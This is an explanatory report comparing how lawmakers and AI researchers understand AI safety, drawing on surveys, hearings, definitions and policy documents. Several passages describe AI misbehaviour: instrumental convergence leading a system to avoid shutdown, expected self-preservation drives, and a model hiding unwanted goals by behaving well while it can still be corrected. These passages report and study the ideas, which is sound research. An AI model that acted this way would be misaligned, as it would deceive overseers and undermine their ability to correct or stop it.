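# How government policymakers' mental models of AI safety differ from researchers' models

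## What is being compared and what the evidence can show

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or action outside human direction. It began as a research subject, and the European Union, American states and other governments now legislate on it. Few of the people who write these laws study the technology. They rely on a mental picture of what an AI model is, what could go wrong with it, how far engineers can prevent that, and what prevention costs. Researchers' pictures differ from lawmakers' and from one another. These differences can lead lawmakers to require a safeguard that nobody knows how to build, or researchers to recommend a measure that no legislature could pass.

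In psychology, a mental model is a person's working idea of how something behaves, used to predict what will happen and what an action would do. Mental models consist largely of beliefs about causes, and those beliefs influence which policies people prefer. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)*, a psychology methods paper, cites a study of climate change in which people's beliefs about the cause predicted the remedy they preferred.

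### How to study a mental model

The usual method comes from risk communication, the field that studies how to inform people about hazards. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) object that communicators typically ask technical experts what the public ought to hear without finding out what the public already believes. Their alternative starts with the experts and then examines the public's beliefs as well.

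Investigators first review the science and draw an influence diagram. Each factor that affects the outcome is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when knowing the first should change a prediction about the second. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, call this diagram the "expert mental model". The investigators then interview the other group, starting with a question that reveals as little as possible. *Assessing what to address in science communication* (Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom, 2013) describes interviews from the early 1990s that began by simply asking people to talk about climate change. People brought up the ozone hole and aerosol cans, but rarely energy use. If the interviewers had started by asking about energy, they would have introduced the idea themselves and not learned how rarely people thought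 of it. Interviewers ask specific questions only after the person has run out of things to say. Ten to fifteen interviews often reveal the most common beliefs, and a larger survey can then count how many people hold each one. Finally, the investigators compare the interviewees' mental model with the expert one.

Either map can contain errors. In a study of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff report that residents thought it was a lasting contaminant, like the waste at a toxic dump, when a radon problem is easy to fix. In Kenya, by contrast, food-safety experts had not known that shoppers avoided disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant.

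The method is harder to apply to AI than to radon. Experts agree about radon well enough to draw one diagram, but AI researchers disagree about some of the most important arrows. A lawmaker's belief may therefore match one serious researcher's diagram and contradict another's, and calling it a misconception would mean taking a side in the researchers' dispute.

### A map of one harm

Suppose a persuasive AI system defrauds people of their savings. A simple, illustrative map of this harm has five links, and a rule could apply at each one.

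| Link in the chain | What it depends on | A rule that would act there |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster gets hold of a capable model | Whether the developer keeps the model on its own servers or publishes it for download | Identity checks on customers |
| The model does what the fraudster asks | Its training, and whether the user can remove its safeguards | A duty on developers to test for misuse |
| The messages reach their targets | Telephone, email and social media companies | Duties on those companies |
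| The target believes them | Experience, warnings, filtering software | Labels on AI-generated content |
| The money leaves the account | Checks and delays at the bank | Liability for banks |

A duty to test models provides less protection when the models are published, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it and remove many of the developer's safeguards. A legislator whose mental model omits this connection will expect too much of the duty.

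Researchers can agree on the links in the diagram and still disagree about how strong each one is. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) extracted the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. One guest, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, expects that a persuasive system will have to get past the target's own AI assistant, which will be at least as smart and will work like a spam filter. On that view, the fourth link needs little intervention. Anyone who doubts that ordinary people's assistants will keep pace has reason to want rules earlier in the chain.

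### The two groups and their basic terms

In this report, a policymaker is a legislator, a member of a legislator's staff, a minister or an agency official who shapes or decides rules. A researcher is someone who studies AI systems technically, in a company, a university, an institute or a government body. Some researchers work on safety, while many others work on something else and are indifferent to safety concerns or suspicious of them. Some people are hard to place, but this report counts a scientist who tests models for a government institute as a researcher, and a computer scientist who spends a year's leave in a senator's office as a policymaker for that year. Lobbyists and think-tank analysts belong to neither group, though they carry ideas between the two.

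Much of what the groups disagree about presupposes some idea of how a model is made. A modern language model is a program that contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the first stage of training, the program repeatedly guesses the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct fragments slightly more likely. Later stages strengthen the kinds of answers that human raters, other models or automatic checks score highly. Developers choose the data, the scoring and the procedure, but they do not set individual parameters by hand.

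Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. It is difficult partly because a training score only approximates what people want. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, for example, training can produce a model that sounds confident when it is wrong. Alignment is narrower than safety, since a model that does what its user intends is dangerous if the user intends harm.

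An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. Testers might measure a capability by checking whether the model can break into a simulated computer network, or measure a tendency by giving it a task it can finish only by cheating and counting how often it cheats. The results matter most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because nobody has prior experience of what those models can do.

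### Four kinds of difference

A senator and a researcher may give different answers about AI because they disagree about the facts, understand a word differently, hold different values or have different roles. The first three explanations are somewhat simplified from Koçak and colleagues, who sort the premises of an argument into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations.

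In this report, differences of fact include differing forecasts and beliefs about causes, because evidence can in principle settle them, even if it arrives late. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who holds that permanent control of a superintelligent system is impossible, clearly differ in this way. According to Koçak and colleagues, both men consider human extinction unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology, but they disagree about things such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

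Differences in meaning are easier to miss. Engineers use "100-year flood" to mean a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year, but Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom note that the public takes the phrase to mean something more likely and more predictable than the percentage suggests. Hudson-Doyle, Thompson and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference with "uncertainty" in *Using mental models as a tool to understand perspectives*. When they mapped how people think about it, members of the public focused on control, safety and trust, while scientists focused on formal models of risk and likelihood.

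Two people differ purely in values when they accept the same facts and use the same words but still disagree. Koçak and colleagues find such a difference in the debate over AI companions, between Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion-chatbot company Replika, and the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Huberman disputes that relief from an artificial partner is the good people were seeking, though he does not challenge Kuyda's evidence that her product reduces loneliness.

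That scheme does not include role, because podcast guests do not have to vote. But role alone can make two people with identical mental models say different things in public. A legislator has to vote on a bill on a certain day, and voting no is also a decision because it keeps the existing law. A researcher with the same beliefs can write that the question is open and run another experiment. The difference is one of degree, since a company researcher who must approve a product release also has a deadline, and a legislature can delay a decision by setting up a study committee.

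Sorting a dispute this way suggests what might help. Data can narrow a difference over facts, and an agreed definition can remove a difference over meaning. Differences over values call for bargaining. When the difference comes from people's roles, more research may not help the legislator much, but advice on what to do before the research is finished may help a good deal.

Transcripts can leave out much of a speaker's reasoning. *Why They Disagree* found that speakers stated about 91% of their factual premises outright but left roughly 40% of their definitions and evaluations unspoken. It also found that many opinions that sound opposed are compatible. Language models compared optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and found contradictions in 82% of the pairs on existential risk, but in only 37% of those on jobs and 26% of those on human relationships. Language models also extracted the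 arguments, and humans checked those extracted from thirty speakers, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### What each kind of evidence reveals and hides

Interviews come closest to revealing a person's mental model, because people can explain themselves in their own words. But interviewers can easily spoil the results by correcting mistakes, and Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom find that experts in the subject have particular trouble resisting this. This is a problem for AI, because the people most eager to interview officials often have something to teach them. Officials may also have career or party reasons to be careful, even when the interviewer promises anonymity. A dozen interviews also cannot show how common a belief is. Group discussions are less suitable than interviews for studying mental models, because participants hold back beliefs that the others do not share.

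Surveys can count how many policymakers support a position, but the researchers choose how that position is worded. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) surveyed American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of those who answered, 96% supported the careful management of AI, a goal so broad that it is hard to imagine anyone opposing it. Support was 45% for a specific measure, legislation requiring companies to perform risk assessments for certain AI products. The survey went to 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices responded, about 2%. The sample resembled the full population in most respects, with somewhat too many Republicans, but legislators who answer an email about AI may well care more about the subject than those who don't.

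Even a careful survey can be reported misleadingly. In *Introducing LEAP*, a panel survey on the future of AI, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of very rapid progress by 2030. The experts had actually estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The institute corrected the wording after readers noticed the error.

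Hearing transcripts record what legislators say unprompted by survey questions, but legislators at hearings are also performing. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, collected transcripts of 16,130 US congressional hearings and describe the questions as frequently "rhetorical, adversarial, or performative". Their software identified the questioner's party from the wording of a question alone 59% of the time, 8 percentage points better than always guessing the more common party. It did no better than chance in some committees and passed 70% in others, so how much a question reflects party varies by committee. The answers depend on who is invited to testify. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, found that the witnesses at six Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Official transcripts also take between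 two months and two years to appear, which is a long time in this field.

A bill is precise because its words will bind people, but it is a poor record of what anyone believed. Jacobson and colleagues trace a 2019 Idaho bill on software that courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. The first version required proof that such tools were free of bias. One representative denied that the bias existed, a spokesman for defence lawyers said that the existing bail system was the real injustice, and others doubted that such proof was possible. The sponsor settled for openness, saying that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bias test was removed, and the bill passed unanimously. Someone who read only the statute would conclude that Idaho's legislators worried about secrecy and gave no thought to bias. That reader also couldn't tell whether the test was dropped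 because members thought it unnecessary or because they thought it impossible, which are quite different mental models. Reports by study committees preserve more of the argument, which is why Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) chose them over bills in *Regulating AI*.

Think-tank papers show which version of the research was available to policymakers, often in the same phrases that later appear in speeches, but they do not show that any policymaker read or believed them. Think tanks choose findings that support a recommendation, and may write with a funder or a particular office in mind.

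### Studies that come close to asking both groups

The best evidence would be a single survey that asked policymakers and AI researchers the same questions, but a search of the literature found none. The three closest studies each lack one of the two groups.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compares how 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters judged the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. Voters' opinions matter to politicians, but they are not direct evidence of what politicians themselves think.

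Jacobson and colleagues took many of the questions in their survey of state legislators word for word from *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed the public and "experts". The experts were 425 technology workers on an online master's course in computer science. They know far more about software than most legislators do, but few can have been AI researchers, so the shared questions don't make this a direct comparison of legislators with researchers. Both surveys also predate ChatGPT.

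The Forecasting Research Institute put the same forecasting questions to 76 computer scientists, 119 people who work on AI policy at organisations such as Brookings and RAND, and groups of economists and industry staff. Of 408 comparisons between groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20. The policy group contains analysts and advisers, not serving lawmakers, and forecasts test only differences of fact. Still, the result counts against the idea that people who work on policy expect a different future from people who work on the technology, and if legislators do expect a different one, they probably did not get that view from advisers like these.

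The date of a survey matters as much as its sample. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports, from a later round in April and May 2026, that within nine months experts had raised their expectations of AI's impact. Comparing what legislators said in early 2022 with what researchers say now would therefore capture changes in views over time as well as any difference between the two groups.

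## What researchers believe and where they disagree

AI researchers disagree about whether advanced systems will have goals of their own and how much control people will keep over them. A legislator can hold a view that most safety researchers reject but many machine-learning professors share.

### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about existential risk from AI. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About 66% of participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Participants rated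 their agreement with nine statements, several of them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that warnings of catastrophe are overstated, and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they wanted to build AGI later or never. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, and 51% expected advanced systems to develop these drives.

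These clusters are tendencies, and many people fit neither neatly. Field counted two beliefs as linked when their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 78% (77% in the detailed results) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both statements. These views are compatible, since someone can find the public warnings exaggerated and still want colleagues to work on the problem.

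Safety researchers differed most from the rest. Their average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.3 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 2.9 for academics and 2.7 for people in industry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some basic ideas in AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to lead to the same intermediate steps. For example, a system with almost any goal will achieve less if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. The figures were similar for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable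 than their supervisors. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem. Safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than their colleagues about standard machine-learning techniques.

Among Field's respondents, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read that literature, which would produce the same pattern. Field also had respondents read a short passage, which for some was a forceful argument for concern, and their views barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result gives lawmakers little reason to dismiss a sceptical professor as merely uninformed.

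### Concern and greatest worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, seem at first to contradict Field. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024 and asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of answers concerned existential risk, which ranked sixteenth. Malicious use ranked first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

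The two results are compatible because the questions are different. A person can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and about many other things too. When asked to name only one worry, the same person may name something else.

The samples also differ, but the safety researchers in Field's sample explain little of the gap. Academics alone averaged 3.95 out of 5 on whether researchers should be concerned, almost the same as the whole sample. Self-selection could matter more, since about 10% of the people Field emailed responded, and people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had a response rate of 7.6% but covered a wider range of subjects.

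The 3% figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. They counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, and had other categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. These categories and existential risk add up to 12%, but the share of people is probably lower because the team could put one answer in up to three categories. So the share of researchers whose main worry involves losing control of AI may be two or three times the 3% figure, but nearly nine in ten named something else.

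About half of the researchers (51%) thought AGI was inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones. Their data can't establish this, because the number of people who rank a risk first doesn't measure how likely or severe it is. The survey does show that a politician would be wrong to say that AI researchers in general put extinction first.

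### What counts as a catastrophe

Forecasts of catastrophe differ widely, partly because "catastrophe" has no standard meaning. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For 18 of 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years, assuming no additional safeguards, was at least 10%. But an outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone.

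The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used a far higher threshold, an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. For 2100, the figures were 2% and 10%. The same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Because these questions differ, one person could give high, low and middling answers without contradiction. The often-repeated "10% chance" from a 2022 survey of experts likewise means little without the question that was asked.

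Experts also disagree about timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 round, the median expert expected AGI, if it comes this century, to arrive by 2050. The middle half of the forecast ran from 2039 to 2065. Results from the panel's earlier rounds suggest that profession doesn't explain such differences.

Some people in government expect AGI sooner than this. Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed policymakers, military planners and technical experts who work on national security. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that most of them expect "AGI-like systems" within a few years. The two surveys used different definitions, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the security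 survey. Even so, the security survey's result does not fit well with the idea that researchers are alarmed while officials are complacent.

The researchers' later dates are not necessarily more accurate. The spring panel also forecast results on a benchmark that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete, based on how long they would take a human expert. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on 3.4-hour tasks. Before the survey closed in May, testers had already measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

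### Divisions among safety researchers

Safety researchers disagree among themselves too. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews held from March 2023 to February 2024 with 17 specialists, including staff of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their most common fear was that an AI system with the wrong goals would take control from people. Others rejected the assumptions behind that scenario and worried more about extreme inequality, failing institutions or people gradually losing influence over their own affairs.

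The experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* also disagreed about what their field had done wrong. Some thought it relied too much on theory and put people off with extreme views, while others thought it had helped the leading companies race one another. Some called the campaign to pause AI development unhelpful. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential and unusually pessimistic group, was available to take part. But the interviews do show that two witnesses who both call themselves AI safety experts may give a committee quite different advice.

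Since then, attention has shifted towards AI systems that do AI research. If each system could design a better successor, progress might accelerate beyond human control. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than people at the leading companies.

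Company researchers may know more because they see unreleased models, but they may also have a stake in believing that their work will change the world. The interviews can't separate these explanations. The team also recruited many participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, so 20 out of 25 is not an estimate for the whole field. Still, the subject is hardly a fringe concern. The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

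### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the main alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect society to absorb it about as fast as it absorbed earlier inventions. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they consider electricity and the internet normal too.

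Much of their case is about the delay between an invention and its effects. After researchers develop a method, companies have to turn it into products, early users have to find out what the products are good for, and organisations have to change how they work. Before a hospital can rely on a model for diagnosis, for example, someone must test it on patients, train the staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan adds, in slides on the same argument, that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it will be useful. If these delays last decades, governments can watch what goes wrong and adjust.

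Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment. They expect that companies and public bodies will generally try a system on minor tasks before using it for important ones, so dangerous behaviour should appear while it is still easy to correct. Engineers can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it and add fail-safes, as they do with other machines that sometimes fail. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences close to the harm. A model asked to draft a polite email lacks the information to identify the sender as a fraudster, but an email provider can look for other signs of fraud. In the savings-fraud example, they would put most of the effort into the later links of the chain.

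The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough.

The dispute over control depends on how much a system's past good behaviour proves. A system might have a goal its developers would not want and understand that they will retrain it if they notice. It would then have a reason to behave well while they can still correct it, so years of good behaviour on minor tasks would be weak evidence about what it will do with more power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this possibility as speculative, while many safety researchers think it likely enough to plan for.

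Slow adoption also offers less protection if AI companies are the first important users, because a company can use its own models for AI research without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release.

Both sides can cite recent events. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* refers to recent cybersecurity incidents in which people lost control of frontier models, which counts against the view that ordinary precautions are already working. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out points of agreement among AI researchers, notes that researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them.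 This suggests that ordinary engineering can prevent some failures, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but that companies will not always use it unless someone makes them.

### What researchers want from governments

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* surveyed AI experts and American voters in October 2023 about who should manage most of the risks from advanced AI. More than half of each group chose international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations. About 15% of the experts and 26% of the voters chose companies. Experts were less keen than voters to slow AI down and more inclined to maintain or increase its pace.

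The most popular answer is of little use to a national legislator because it combined binding treaties with the work of charities and didn't cover what a parliament should do before a treaty exists. The experts were the few who replied out of 8,000 invited conference authors, so the exact percentages may not hold for the field.

Experts in later studies agreed that companies should not be left to decide alone. O'Donovan and colleagues found that two-thirds of researchers would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey in which experts were more optimistic about AI than the public but shared its desire for more regulation. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and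 the public the most vulnerable.

Researchers agree less as proposals become more specific. Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. Their interviewees were split on whether such limits are a good idea, and some thought certain remedies could do more harm than the problem. Almost all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. A legislator will therefore probably win researchers' support more easily for a disclosure rule than for one that stops development at a fixed point.

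| Subject | What most researchers share | What divides them | Which group holds what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | Technical researchers should be concerned about it | Whether people overstate it | Safety researchers say no; academics and industry researchers are split |
| Greatest worry | No single worry dominates, and few put extinction first | How much attention future systems deserve beside present harms | Researchers who think AGI inevitable name existential risk or alignment more often |
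| Control | Only about a third say that we can always turn AIs off | Whether ordinary safeguards are enough without alignment | Narayanan and Kapoor say yes; the AI Futures Project says no |
| Speed | No common date for AGI | Whether AI research by AI will cause explosive growth | Academics are more sceptical than researchers at the leading companies |
| Policy | Companies should not manage the risks alone, and transparency helps | Red lines and the pace of development | Interviewed researchers split on red lines; in 2023, experts favoured slowing down less than voters did |

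## What lawmakers mean by AI and by safety

A law on AI applies only to systems that fit its definition of AI, and officials have to decide which ones do. Seattle's city employees, for example, did not consider licence-plate-reading cameras to be AI. The researchers who found this then asked AI specialists what counts as AI.

### Definitions of AI

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) describes two surveys from 2019. In the first, 98 AI researchers rated six technologies. Of the researchers, 93% considered Apple's assistant Siri to be AI and 80% said the same of licence-plate readers, while none chose binoculars. Only the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, clearly divided them, with 60% considering it AI.

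The team then sorted definitions into two kinds. The first compares machines with people, and the second is based on how well a machine reasons or achieves a set goal. Only 18 researchers wrote their own definition, and 72% of those definitions were of the second kind. In the other survey, 86 researchers chose from four ready-made definitions, and 65% preferred one of the second kind. The team also collected 40 policy documents on AI. Of the definitions in them, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

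These results are now dated, and they do not cleanly compare researchers with lawmakers because companies and campaigning organisations wrote some of the documents. Krafft and colleagues feared that defining AI by its likeness to humans would draw attention to future machines and away from software already in use, a plausible concern that they did not test.

Some important laws have since adopted the researchers' kind of definition. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 follows a definition that Krafft and colleagues recommended, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Neither definition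 mentions human intelligence, and a licence-plate reader fits both. A vacuum cleaner that only follows rules written by its programmers probably falls outside the European definition, because the Act's preamble excludes such systems.

The American definition assumes that people define an AI system's objectives. The European one refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" and does not require a person to have defined them, a difference that matters for safety. Krafft and colleagues liked the OECD wording because it makes clear that the goals belong to people. A researcher who fears that training can give a system goals nobody chose would prefer the European wording because it allows for that possibility.

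Some descriptions of AI still compare it with people. The Illinois report, one of the state committee reports that Migineishvili and colleagues studied, describes generative AI as "systems that simulate human-produced content". Other reports contain no definition, and Oregon set up its committee partly to find one.

In September 2026, President Trump also made "Super Intelligence" the US federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In early December, after that deadline, some agencies still wrote "AI" and the meaning of the new term was still unclear (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump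 called the new term "a much more accurate term", but some experts said it was more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

Researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. A memo about controlling superintelligence could now be about an agency's document-search software, while a research paper with the same title would be about a machine that might escape human control.

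### What "safety" covers in policy

Policymakers use "safety" in at least four overlapping senses. They may mean protection from a list of harms, such as fraud or discrimination. They may mean product safety, as with cars and medicines. They may mean that a model doesn't help hostile states, terrorists or criminals. Or they may mean preventing a catastrophe.

*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents that use the word "safety" very differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which had no legal force, combines the first two senses. It treats discrimination as a safety problem, recommends independent audits, and aims to keep risk acceptably low in normal use. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, was mainly about models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage. A hiring model that rejects women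 could therefore be safe under the Californian bill and unsafe under the Blueprint.

Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that different groups can use together without agreeing on what it means. This is useful in politics. President Biden's 2023 executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI covered civil rights, lost jobs and biological weapons, so people with quite different worries could support it. But a bill has to state who must do what, and some supporters will then find that it leaves out their worry. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, made a similar objection at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, which focused mainly on catastrophic risk. She asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs also faces an "existential" threat.

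Product safety is probably the sense most familiar to legislators, because governments have long regulated products. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how US officials crash cars with dummies inside, publish the results and set standards. The comparison works less well for a general-purpose model, because a car has a known use, while the same model may draft letters in one office and help select military targets in another. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that engineers in fields such as defence always assess safety for a particular setting and have no method for certifying "general" safety. On that view, a legislator who asks whether a model is safe also needs to specify the setting.

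News reports can use "safety" in a narrower sense without saying so. The headline of Rozen (2026) is *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, but the tests described in the article measure only how well models can hack into computers. A model that is bad at hacking could cause no concern in these tests and still give dangerous medical advice.

### Safety as an unsolved problem

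All four policy senses describe a result that a government wants. Researchers want results too, but they also treat AI safety as a field of study, which includes problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes several of these problems. Human ratings can guide training only while the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers on scalable oversight try to get past that limit. In one proposal, called debate, a model answers a question and a second system, often a copy of the first, attacks the answer. The first model defends it, and a human judges who won. Researchers hope that a person who could not have checked the answer alone can still follow the argument. A model's behaviour in tests also may not reveal why it behaves that way, so interpretability researchers try to work out what it computes internally. It is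 also hard to check whether training has removed an unwanted behaviour.

A legislature can require seat belts because manufacturers know how to make them. A law requiring that a model never deceive its users would demand something researchers are still trying to achieve. If a company fails to comply, a legislator who thinks of safety only as a product standard may blame laziness. That might be the cause, but it might also be that no reliable method exists, and the legislator can't tell which from the law's wording.

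Researchers do not agree on the scope of the word "safety" either. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini think most safety researchers would accept a broad definition that includes any project aiming to reduce harm from AI. In practice, they argue, many reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat work on bias, privacy or misinformation as marginal. They want the field to apply the broad definition consistently, partly because the definition determines which experts politicians hear from about safety. They also oppose treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. *Safety Co-Option* argues nearly the opposite, that the AI debate has drifted too far from what safety engineers mean by the word.

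Under the broad definition, safety includes every harm from AI, so a "safety bill" could be about almost anything, and its sponsor still has to choose which harms to address. But the narrow definition makes it easy to dismiss a present harm as someone else's responsibility.

### From "safety" to "security"

In 2025 the British and American governments removed "safety" from the names of their AI testing bodies. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

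"Security" is ambiguous too. Experts told Axios that AI security means protecting models from outside threats, such as hackers or people who tamper with training data (*Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*). In the British institute's new name, "security" mainly means protecting the country from people who use models to do harm. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate Chinese term for security because the shared word makes standards and risk reviews ambiguous.

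*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) draws a more general distinction between safety and security. Safety depends on how much risk a society will tolerate from a whole system, including the people who use it and the ways they will predictably misuse it. Security depends on a written policy, and a breach is anything that policy forbids. The paper concludes that much of what AI laws call safety is security, because the laws enforce limits that developers set for themselves. This describes rules built around companies' own safety frameworks well, but it fits the AI Bill of Rights poorly because that document starts from harm to the public.

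The British change was smaller in practice than it sounded. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that a new team would study criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children. In the same announcement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), he told the UK Parliament that bias had never been central to the institute's work and that other programmes in his department dealt with it.

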